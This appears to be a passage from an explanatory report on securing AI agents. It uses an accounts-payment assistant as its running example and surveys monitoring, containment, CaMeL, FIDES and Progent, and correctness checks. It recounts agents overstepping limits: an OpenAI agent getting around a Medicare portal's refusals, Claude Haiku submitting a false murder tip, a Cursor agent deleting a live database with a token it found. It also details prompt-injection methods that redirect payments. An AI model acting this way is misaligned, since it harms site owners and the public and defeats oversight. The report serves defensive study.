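People pay more attention to some questions than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests. The accounts company could therefore ask a manager to approve each week's batch of payments, with new account numbers highlighted, instead of every tool call. The harness should take those account numbers from the payment drafts, since the assistant's summary could be wrong or influenced by a planted sentence. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

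### Gaps in what a monitor sees

A monitor can't judge an action that its records omit or describe wrongly. In Codex, tools from external servers run outside the sandbox, so a log of the sandbox alone would miss what they do. In group chats like those in LivePI, if the harness records an attacker's message as the user's, a classifier that relies on user messages to establish consent could treat the request as permission.

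A monitor that reads the supplier's email can be misled by the same sentence that misled the assistant. Anthropic's classifier avoids most of this risk because it doesn't receive tool results, but without them it can't determine where a value came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation for coding. It would matter more for payments, because a correct account number from the company's records and a thief's number from an email look alike in a tool call. The harness would need to check the account number separately against the supplier's record.

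Harm can also build up over several steps that are each acceptable. An output filter, or a monitor that checks each call or session separately, can miss a caller who collects a supplier's details one conversation at a time. To detect the pattern, the monitor would have to keep a running record of what each outsider has received. The company would then store more personal data, and for longer, than it might otherwise want, and combinations of harmless events would trigger more false alarms.

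Someone has to respond to the alarms. Most alarms are likely to be false, and staff who have dismissed 20 of them may not open the next one. An alarm that automatically pauses the agent doesn't depend on their attention, though staff may turn off the automatic pause if it keeps delaying payments.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The site publishes aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that hold patients' claims. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its response.

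- **18 June:** An experimental model was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of its requests and the agent found a way around the blocks. It reached internal files, credentials and unpublished aggregate statistics, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).
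- **11 August:** OpenAI discovered the access, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The company itself gives the date as mid-August.
- **10 September:** OpenAI notified Services Australia by email, using a public mailbox for reports of security flaws.
- **15 September:** Services Australia passed the report to ASD.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public.

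The government therefore learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 54 days to find it and another 30 to send the email. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI found the access while reviewing earlier training and test runs. It had started the review after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. From its records, OpenAI could reconstruct the agent's actions and conclude that no patient records had been accessed, but nothing had stopped the agent in June. A monitor could be set to interrupt an agent when a run of refusals is followed by access to internal files.

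*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that government systems also failed to detect the breach, and that the official investigation will ask why. OpenAI's review found activity at three more Australian agencies, but no access to individual crime or medical records there. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company says it has since added monitoring and network restrictions, and that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October.

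### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated process in which the model invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for information about the case. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe a suspect.

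The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked the model's actions only against that list could have approved the tip. A rule that held every form sent to an outside website would have caught it regardless of its content.

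Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had already classed it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes a police statement calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic ended the automated process and added a validation step for future tests.

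In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An instruction in the prompt relies on the model to recognize when to stop, while a check in the harness can hold the request whatever the model expects.

According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic later ran its automatic blocking tools on the incidents it had reported, and the tools blocked them all. The test is useful because it replays real actions instead of invented ones. But Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong in each case, so the result is weaker evidence of how the tools would handle the next unexpected action. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that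 its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

Log retention matters more when incidents are discovered late. According to the Mitiga co-founder's article, companies typically keep audit logs for 90 days, which would have left Services Australia six days after OpenAI's email to save its evidence. A 30-day limit on full logs would have erased the text behind both incidents before anyone knew to look for it.

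## What limits the damage when an agent is misled or goes wrong?

Filters and monitors sometimes miss a bad instruction or action. Containment still limits the damage, because the bank, the operating system or the harness enforces the same restrictions on every action, whether or not anything flags it as bad.

### Limits on access, destinations and money

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. The accounts assistant needs to read invoices and supplier records and to draft payments. It doesn't need to edit bank details, release funds or delete anything, so the company gives it a login without those rights. A planted sentence could still make the assistant draft a payment the company doesn't owe, but the assistant couldn't redirect the money or send it. But the company has to choose these permissions before it knows every task. If staff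 sometimes want the assistant to correct a supplier's address, someone may grant it full editing rights and never withdraw them.

A program uses a credential, such as a password or an access token, to prove that it may use a system. If the assistant's token expires an hour after the payment run starts, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it, though an attacker who hijacks the assistant during that hour still can. The harness can also attach the token to each request itself, so that the token never appears in the prompt and the model can't copy it into an email.

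A sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can reach. Suppose a supplier sends a spreadsheet and the agent writes a short program to add up its figures. If the sandbox contains only that spreadsheet, the program can't read the payroll files or search the computer for saved passwords. The program could still damage the spreadsheet, so the company should keep the original outside the sandbox.

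The company can also list the network destinations that the assistant's software may contact, such as the accounting system and the model provider, and block all others. Stolen bank details then can't go straight to a thief's server. They could still leave through a permitted service such as a mail server, which delivers to almost any address, so the email tool needs its own list of allowed recipients. Network limits can fail too. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its network access on 20 September 2026.

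A spending cap limits the loss when a bad payment gets past the other controls. It matters most if the company lets the assistant release small payments without a clerk's approval. Suppose the payment system accepts at most 5,000 per payment and 20,000 a week from the assistant. If the assistant misread an invoice for 1,090 as 10,900, the system would reject the payment, but it would accept the payment if the assistant misread the amount as 1,900. A thief who knew the per-payment cap could split a large sum into small payments, but the weekly cap would limit the total to 20,000 a week.

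Finally, the company can make actions reversible. The supplier database can keep deleted records for a month, the mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a new bank account can take effect only after two working days. This lets the assistant do more without a person's approval, but someone has to notice a mistake before these periods end.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

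Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task.

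PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. But the token also worked for every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deletion, and Crane said Railway had given no warning of this. A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

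No attacker was involved. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Railway confirmed the part about permissions. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, the company's head of solutions, wrote that the agent had used a token stored on the user's machine, and that Railway had accepted the request as it would one from a person's command line. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account.

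Several ordinary limits would have prevented or reduced the loss. A token restricted to domains couldn't have deleted a volume, a sandbox without the unrelated file would have kept the token from the agent, and backups stored elsewhere would have survived. PocketOS did have a written rule telling the agent not to run certain destructive commands unless the user asked, and the agent quoted that rule afterwards.

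Tom's Hardware reports that Crane announced the recovery of the data on 27 April. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those deletions. Crane discovered the loss quickly enough that this delay would have helped. But 24 April was a Friday, and a company that didn't notice a Friday-afternoon deletion until Monday would have missed the 48-hour window.

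### Authorizing each action

The token that PocketOS's agent found was genuine, so it passed Railway's identity check. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) argues that identity systems establish who may act but not whether a particular action should run. In Fatmi's design, a checking program outside the model compares each proposed action with fixed rules and, if they allow it, issues a signed permit for that action alone. The tool refuses any request without a matching permit. If the checking program fails, the action doesn't run.

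Fatmi, whose company develops Faramesh, tested it on a single computer. Half of the decisions took 2.24 milliseconds or less, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. But the paper also says that no action ran without a permit in 99.93% of attempts, and attributes the rest to faults introduced on purpose in the test. An outside test would be needed to establish whether any action actually ran without a permit.

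Such a checking program still needs rules, and a company can't easily write one set that suits every task. Rules that let the assistant handle supplier queries, payments and changes of address would permit far more than it needs to make this week's payments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore generates the rules for each task separately.

A rule in Progent names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For the payment run, one rule might let the assistant search for emails received this week, and another might let it draft payments to suppliers on file. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. For example, once the assistant has found which suppliers sent invoices, the new rules might let it draft payments only to those suppliers.

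The planted sentence could also mislead this model into proposing a rule that allows edits to bank details. Progent therefore sends each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old rules block. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

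On agents running GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of indirect injection, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The number of completed tasks changed little on either benchmark. The tests approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, and Shi, He and colleagues doubt that a person without further knowledge could have told them apart.

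When Ma and colleagues tested Progent on open-ended tasks, the agent lost most of its utility, possibly because a request such as "deal with whatever the suppliers have sent" gives the rule-writing model little to work from. Progent's rules also cover a call's arguments but not where they came from. If the user asks the assistant to update supplier records, a rule that allows the update would accept a thief's account number unless the rule listed the correct one.

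### CaMeL: planning before reading

In the ordinary agent loop, the model reads the supplier's email and then chooses the next action, so the email can influence the choice. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the model choose the actions before it has read anything but the request. The design develops Willison's 2023 proposal to give tools to one model and untrusted text to another. It works as follows:

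1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that would carry out the request.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results as variables, and the planning model never sees what the variables contain.
3. Where the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return values of the kind the program asked for, such as a number or a date.
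4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from two others inherits the restrictions on both.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with the company's policies. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Both models can still make mistakes. The protection comes from the interpreter, which treats an email as a value to store and pass on, so it doesn't follow instructions in the email. This is similar to a parameterized query, because untrusted text arrives only after the planning model has written the program.

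#### The changed bank account

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to prepare this week's payments to existing suppliers. The planning model writes a program to do this. For each supplier on the company's list, the program searches the mailbox for this week's messages from the address on file, has the reading model extract an invoice number, amount and due date from each, and drafts a payment to the account on file.

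One of those messages contains the sentence asking the assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The sentence reaches the reading model, which may be completely taken in by it. But that model has no tool for changing an account, and the program contains no step that does so. The reading model can only fill in the three fields. When the interpreter comes to the payment draft, it has these records:

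| Value | Where it came from | The company's policy for payment drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Supplier records | Must come from supplier records |
| Amount | Supplier's email | May come from an email |
| Invoice number | Supplier's email | May come from an email |

The draft goes to the right account but could still be for the wrong amount, because the planted text could lead the reading model to return 10,900 for an invoice of 1,090. The company would then overpay the genuine supplier, though the attacker would gain nothing directly.

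If the program looked up the supplier by the name in the email, the account number would depend partly on the email, and the interpreter would record that dependence. A strict policy would then block the payment. A lax one would let the email determine which supplier gets paid, which a dishonest supplier already on file could exploit.

#### When the account number has to come from the email

A new supplier has no record yet, and an existing one may really have changed banks. If the clerk asks the assistant to update supplier records from this week's emails, the planning model correctly writes a program that reads an account number from each email and saves it. The user has already requested the action the attacker needs, so the attacker only has to supply the account number. Ma and colleagues call this parameter injection.

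The interpreter will record that the number came from an email, but that is true of both genuine and fraudulent notices. The company can block the agent from making any such changes and leave them to staff, or it can allow them all and eventually pay a thief. A third option is for the harness to show a clerk the new number and its origin, and hold the change until the clerk has called the supplier. Mail servers can also verify that a message came from the supplier's domain, which would stop a forged address but not a thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

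CaMeL can't handle the vaguest requests, because the planning model has to write the program without knowing what the emails contain. "Deal with whatever the suppliers have sent" might call for a payment, a reply or a corrected address. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what tools return.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop was far larger in AutoDojo's test on GPT-4o-mini, probably because writing a correct program without seeing the data is too hard for such a small model. In the same study, a few attacks got past CaMeL on GPT-5.4 mini. The interpreter may still have worked correctly in those cases, because it enforces only the policies it has, and an attack that works through a permitted value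 doesn't violate them.

### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

CaMeL's records of origin are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and blocks actions that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that applies the technique to an agent that still plans as it goes.

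Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is either *trusted* or *untrusted*, and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If one document has the set of readers A and another has the set B, a text based on both has the readers

A ∩ B,

meaning only the people in both sets. Suppose the clerk, the manager and supplier 1 may read supplier 1's statement, while the clerk, the manager and supplier 2 may read supplier 2's. Only the clerk and the manager may read a summary of the two statements.

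Before a tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against two kinds of policy. The first allows a consequential action, such as a change of bank details, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The second allows the agent to send text only if every recipient is permitted to read it. This second policy would stop the assistant from emailing the summary to supplier 1, even if the cause was the assistant's own mistake rather than an attack. On its own it wouldn't prevent hijacking, but it would limit where a hijacked agent could send data.

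#### Hiding text from the planning model

Under these policies, an ordinary agent could no longer take consequential actions after reading a supplier's email, because its whole prompt would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted parts of a tool result with variables. The model might see the date of an email and a variable in place of the body. It can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents.

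If the model needs information from the email, it can send a question to a second model that has no tools and restrict the form of the answer. For example, it could send the question "Does this email contain an invoice?" and accept only yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into one bit. A company might therefore let the assistant act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, but not on a sentence from one. An answer chosen from eight categories would carry up to three bits (log₂8), which gives an attacker slightly more influence.

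The model can also open a variable and read the full text. FIDES then marks the prompt as untrusted, and the policies restrict everything the agent does afterwards. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, because the agent can read a confusing email and answer the clerk's question about it. After reading the email, however, the agent can no longer change a bank account in that session.

FIDES controls the content that the agent sends but not what outsiders can infer from its behaviour. If the assistant contacted one service for suppliers the company had paid late and another for the rest, an observer could learn from the choice of service whether the company had paid a supplier late. ChatGPT leaked data in a similar way through its choice among unaltered web addresses. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would prevent such leaks, but it would forbid almost any visible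 action after the agent had read something confidential.

#### Results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacker's goals. FIDES without its policies still let through 21, so hiding text wasn't enough by itself. With the policies on, AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks. Costa and colleagues examined these and concluded that none was a real injection, for example because the policies allowed the action by design.

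The result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would appear. A company would have to decide which fields outsiders can write to, and could overlook one.

The share of tasks completed with no attack under way shows the cost:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
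|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average task completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, fell from about 82% to 52% with FIDES, and to 41% when the ordinary agent had to obey the same policies. So the variables recovered about a quarter of the completion rate lost to the policies.

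Many of the banking failures were by design. Seven of the 16 banking tasks depend on what a file or record contains, and several ask the agent to follow instructions in it. Reading the file makes the prompt untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Other failures happened because the model confused one variable with another. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

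Some tasks succeeded for the wrong reason. In one, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o picked out a transaction because of its large amount, then changed the password without opening the untrusted description. The action complied with the policies, but the agent had ignored evidence it needed for a sound decision.

Such controls can also make an agent slower and more expensive. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those acting on tool calls cost up to three times as much as the undefended agent. None offered strong security and high utility with little delay.

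### How often the agent needs approval

Kolluri and colleagues, mostly from the same Microsoft group, consider these comparisons of completed tasks misleading. When a policy blocks a call in the FIDES tests, the agent gets no help from a person and may fail the task. The undefended agent runs every call, as if a person had approved it. In practice, many companies require a person to approve consequential actions, so an agent that can prove some of its actions safe would save that person work.

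They propose two measures. The first is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each:

C(k) = (tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) / (all tasks).

C(0) is the share completed with no approval at all. With no limit on k, the measure becomes the ordinary completion rate.

The group compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action, while the others need it only when a call fails a policy check. The fourth, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES that tells the model which policies apply to each tool, so that it can plan around them. It also has to justify opening a variable before it does so. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

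| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Labels alone removed a third of the approvals without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was small on this model but larger on o4-mini. There, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

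Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit, and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But WASP has only two kinds of user task, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither requires the agent to act on anything an outsider wrote, which the accounts assistant has to do.

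The measures also count an action as needing no approval if it complies with the security policies. Kolluri and colleagues point out that compliance removes the need for approval only as a defence against injection. For example, a payment of 1,900 against an invoice for 1,090 could pass every check on origin and still be wrong.

When Prudentia has to read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text instead of approving each later action. The system then treats the text as trusted, so if an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This is efficient when the email is harmless, but it makes safety depend heavily on one decision. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user would refuse anything that came from an injection, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A clerk who read the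 invoice in the supplier's email, missed the sentence below it and endorsed the email would have authorized the assistant to change the bank account without asking again.

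## How is an agent's work checked for correctness?

An agent can follow its instructions, stay within its permissions and still get the answer wrong. Even with no attacker involved, the accounts assistant might draft a payment of 1,900 for an invoice of 1,090, which is within its limit of 5,000 per payment. To catch such a mistake, the company can choose among several kinds of correctness control:

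| Check | What it establishes | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The draft has an amount, and the amount is a number | An amount of −5 |
| Permitted values | The amount is between 0 and 5,000 | 1,900 instead of 1,090 |
| Agreement with a source record | The amount matches the invoice | An invoice for goods that never arrived |
| Recomputation by code | The lines of the invoice add up to its total | A wrong price on one line |
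| Test of the final state | The payment system holds one new draft for the right amount | A skipped step that happened to do no harm |
| Review by a second model | The draft looks right to another model | A misreading that both models share |
| Review by a person | The draft looks right to someone who knows the business | An error in the 200th draft of the afternoon |

### Valid format and permitted values

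A schema is a machine-readable description of the output a program expects. A schema for payment drafts might require a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, and allow nothing else. The harness can compare the finished output with the schema and reject anything that doesn't fit. Constrained decoding, which *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tests in two versions, prevents bad formats while the model is writing:

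1. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point.
2. Before the model chooses a token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows.
3. It rules out all the others, and the model chooses from what remains.

Enforcing a schema can restrict the amount field to numbers, but it can't ensure that the model writes the correct one. If the correct amount is 1,090, the schema still accepts 1,900. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured both validity and correctness on a benchmark of tool calls. Enforcing a schema didn't change the share of correct calls for the Llama and Mistral models, which already wrote valid calls. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

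Strict formats can do harm. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Jaideep Ray, 2026) found that imposing a hard schema on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters made their output fully valid but their answers less accurate.

Larger models also put wrong values in correctly formatted output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a question, some source text and a schema to fill in. On 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were right, and fewer than half of its responses were right in every field. The best model got 83.0% of values right on these questions, and the best score on meeting transcripts was 23.7%.

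These figures probably overstate the errors an accounts department would see. The scoring required exact matches, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American". The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning or kept it to a minimum. They work for a company whose own model was in the comparison. Still, the gap between valid and correct output appeared for every model.

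Rules on permitted values check a little more than a format schema does. They can require an amount between 0 and 5,000, a currency from a short list and a due date after the invoice date. The amount limit would stop a payment of 109,000 but not one of 1,900.

### Agreement with a source

The easiest way to catch the wrong amount is to have ordinary code compare the draft with the invoice. This works well if the invoice includes structured data. If the invoice is a scanned page, something has to read the amount first. If the assistant reads it both for the draft and for the check, it may make the same mistake twice, and the code would then compare 1,900 with 1,900 and miss the error.

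Because the invoice itself may be wrong, accounts departments often also compare it with the purchase order and the delivery record. If the supplier bills for 12 boxes but the warehouse received 10, the delivery record shows the error.

Code can't make such a direct comparison when the output is prose. Suppose a manager asks what a supplier said about late payment, and the assistant answers that the supplier agreed to wait until March. A grounding check tests whether the retrieved emails support that answer. It typically splits the answer into sentences, compares each with the emails, and flags any whose support score falls below a threshold. It can find both invented details and statements that contradict the emails.

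*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines a statement as grounded if the evidence the system received supports it, whether or not it is true. An accurate summary of a supplier's email would therefore pass the check even if the email falsely claimed that the company had agreed to a price rise, or gave fraudulent details of a new bank account. The check can also flag a true statement if the evidence for it is missing from the retrieved text.

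Researchers often report a detector's accuracy as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unsupported statement a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a median of 0.823 for one checking model across six tests, and 0.867 with questions tailored to each test.

Finding the exact words that lack support is harder. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) measures this with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the unsupported text and flags little else. Its detector scored 0.689 overall and 0.602 on answers from coding agents, where the sources are long and the answers often contain new code.

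Tests can also make detectors look better than they are. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that detectors did considerably worse on errors models made naturally than on a benchmark of artificial errors. On the paper's own benchmark, F1 scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. A few months of emails with one supplier could easily exceed that length.

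These results are a reason to be cautious about vendors' claims. *Deepchecks* (2026) claims that the company's grounding check scores between 0.84 and 0.92 on three datasets, ahead of two competing tools on each. The 0.92 was on a dataset for which GPT-4 wrote the unsupported statements. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), about a product from FlowX, makes a bolder claim in its title, but its experiment tested only a simplified reimplementation of the product.

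### Recomputation by ordinary code

Code can check a model's result by repeating the calculation. If an invoice lists 40 boxes at 25 each and 90 for delivery, the total must be 1,090, so a reading of 1,900 fails the check. Repeating the calculation can't show whether 25 was the agreed price.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measured such a check in Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 edits a spreadsheet with a software library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so Opus can't see their results. The program LibreOffice then recalculates every formula, and a small, separately trained model compares the results with the task. If the small model flags a problem, Opus tries to fix it.

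The check ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the spreadsheets were wrong. It flagged eight of those (20%) and none of the 357 correct ones. Opus repaired six of the eight. The check missed the other 32 errors even though the recalculation was exact. Dastidar suspects that using code instead of a model to compare the results would have caught many more.

When Opus did the comparison on its own work, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. This evidence is weak because it comes from single runs, small counts and a company's evaluation of its own product, but it fits earlier findings that models rate their own output too favorably.

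### Preconditions and postconditions

A precondition is something that must be true before a tool runs, and a postcondition is something that must be true afterwards. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces the idea to classical planning programs, which described each action by what it required and what it changed. In *ToolGate* (2026), the harness runs a tool only if its precondition holds, and adds the result to its record of the task only if the postcondition holds.

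For a payment draft, the company could set these conditions:

- **Before the call:** the supplier is on file, the invoice is unpaid, and the amount equals the invoice total.
- **After the call:** the payment system contains exactly one draft for that invoice, with the right account and amount.

The harness should read the new draft back from the payment system rather than rely on the assistant's report. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that treat a command as successful after it has failed without an error message, then build later steps on it. The assistant may also mistake success for failure and create a second draft if the payment system saves the first but its confirmation gets lost. Checking the postcondition would expose both mistakes.

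How reliably a constraint holds depends on how it is enforced. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish constraints stated only in the prompt, constraints that code tests, and constraints that can't be broken because the program lacks the capability to do so. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a model. Although 82% of these places had checks before and after the call, only 5.3% met every constraint they considered necessary.

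The STORM agent asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." The check is flawed because the program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval.

The 5.3% figure reflects a demanding standard, since a place failed if it left even one of about five necessary constraints unmet. A model proposed the constraints from a description of each task, and people reviewed them. But the gaps had practical consequences. Weng and colleagues triggered 38 faults in running software, and a small code change that enforced the missing constraint stopped all 38.

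### Tests of the final state

A final-state test examines the stored data after the agent has finished, as AgentDojo does. Before deployment, the company can give the assistant invented invoices with known answers and compare every draft with those answers. In live work the company has no answer key, but it can still check general rules, such as that the drafts should add up to the total of the approved invoices and that no invoice should have two drafts.

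An agent can reach the correct final state through a bad procedure. If the accounts assistant drafts a correct payment without checking the delivery record, it may pay for missing goods the next time. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counted runs as failures if the agent reached the right result but broke a rule along the way. This lowered the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 79% to 58% on retail tasks and from 60% to 44% on airline tasks. A model judged the procedures, and people who checked a sample of 150 assessments found 89.3% of them correct.

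### Review by a second model or a person

A model judge reads an agent's work and decides whether it is correct. It can check things that are hard to write rules for, such as whether a reply answers a supplier's question.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a model judge with careful human review of a food-and-drink ordering agent. In one batch of test conversations, the judge caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge was worst at catching problems that developed over several messages, such as an item appearing in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered.

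Much of the fault lay in how the company used the judge. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about errors in the cart or in order confirmation. It filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization. The final pass-or-fail decision ignored the judge's scores and depended on crashes and a few fixed tests. An accounting firm could make the same mistake by asking a judge whether a payment summary is clear and polite, but not whether the amount is right.

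A judge's accuracy can also change when the agent is updated, even if the judge stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that each new version of an agent produces different output for the judge to assess. A company therefore needs to measure the judge's error rate again after each update.

#### Shared errors

A second model will catch fewer of an agent's errors if the two tend to make the same mistakes. *Pramana* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A judge that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's would approve those shared errors.

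Adding judges from other companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For n judges, the equivalent number of independent judges is

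n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

On 300 comparisons about safety, the three judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a payment, so the judges' errors could be correlated differently on invoices. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two different kinds of model judge shared errors, and that using higher-priced versions didn't remove them.

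A human reviewer has knowledge that the models lack, but the quality of the review depends on how much time the reviewer has. The reviewers of the ordering agent read whole conversations and the tool calls behind them. Staff who click through approval requests do much less, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The accounts company could have a clerk thoroughly check a random sample of drafts. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong draft (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The sample would help the company estimate its error rate, but checking it wouldn't stop wrong payments outside the sample.

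### Invented package names

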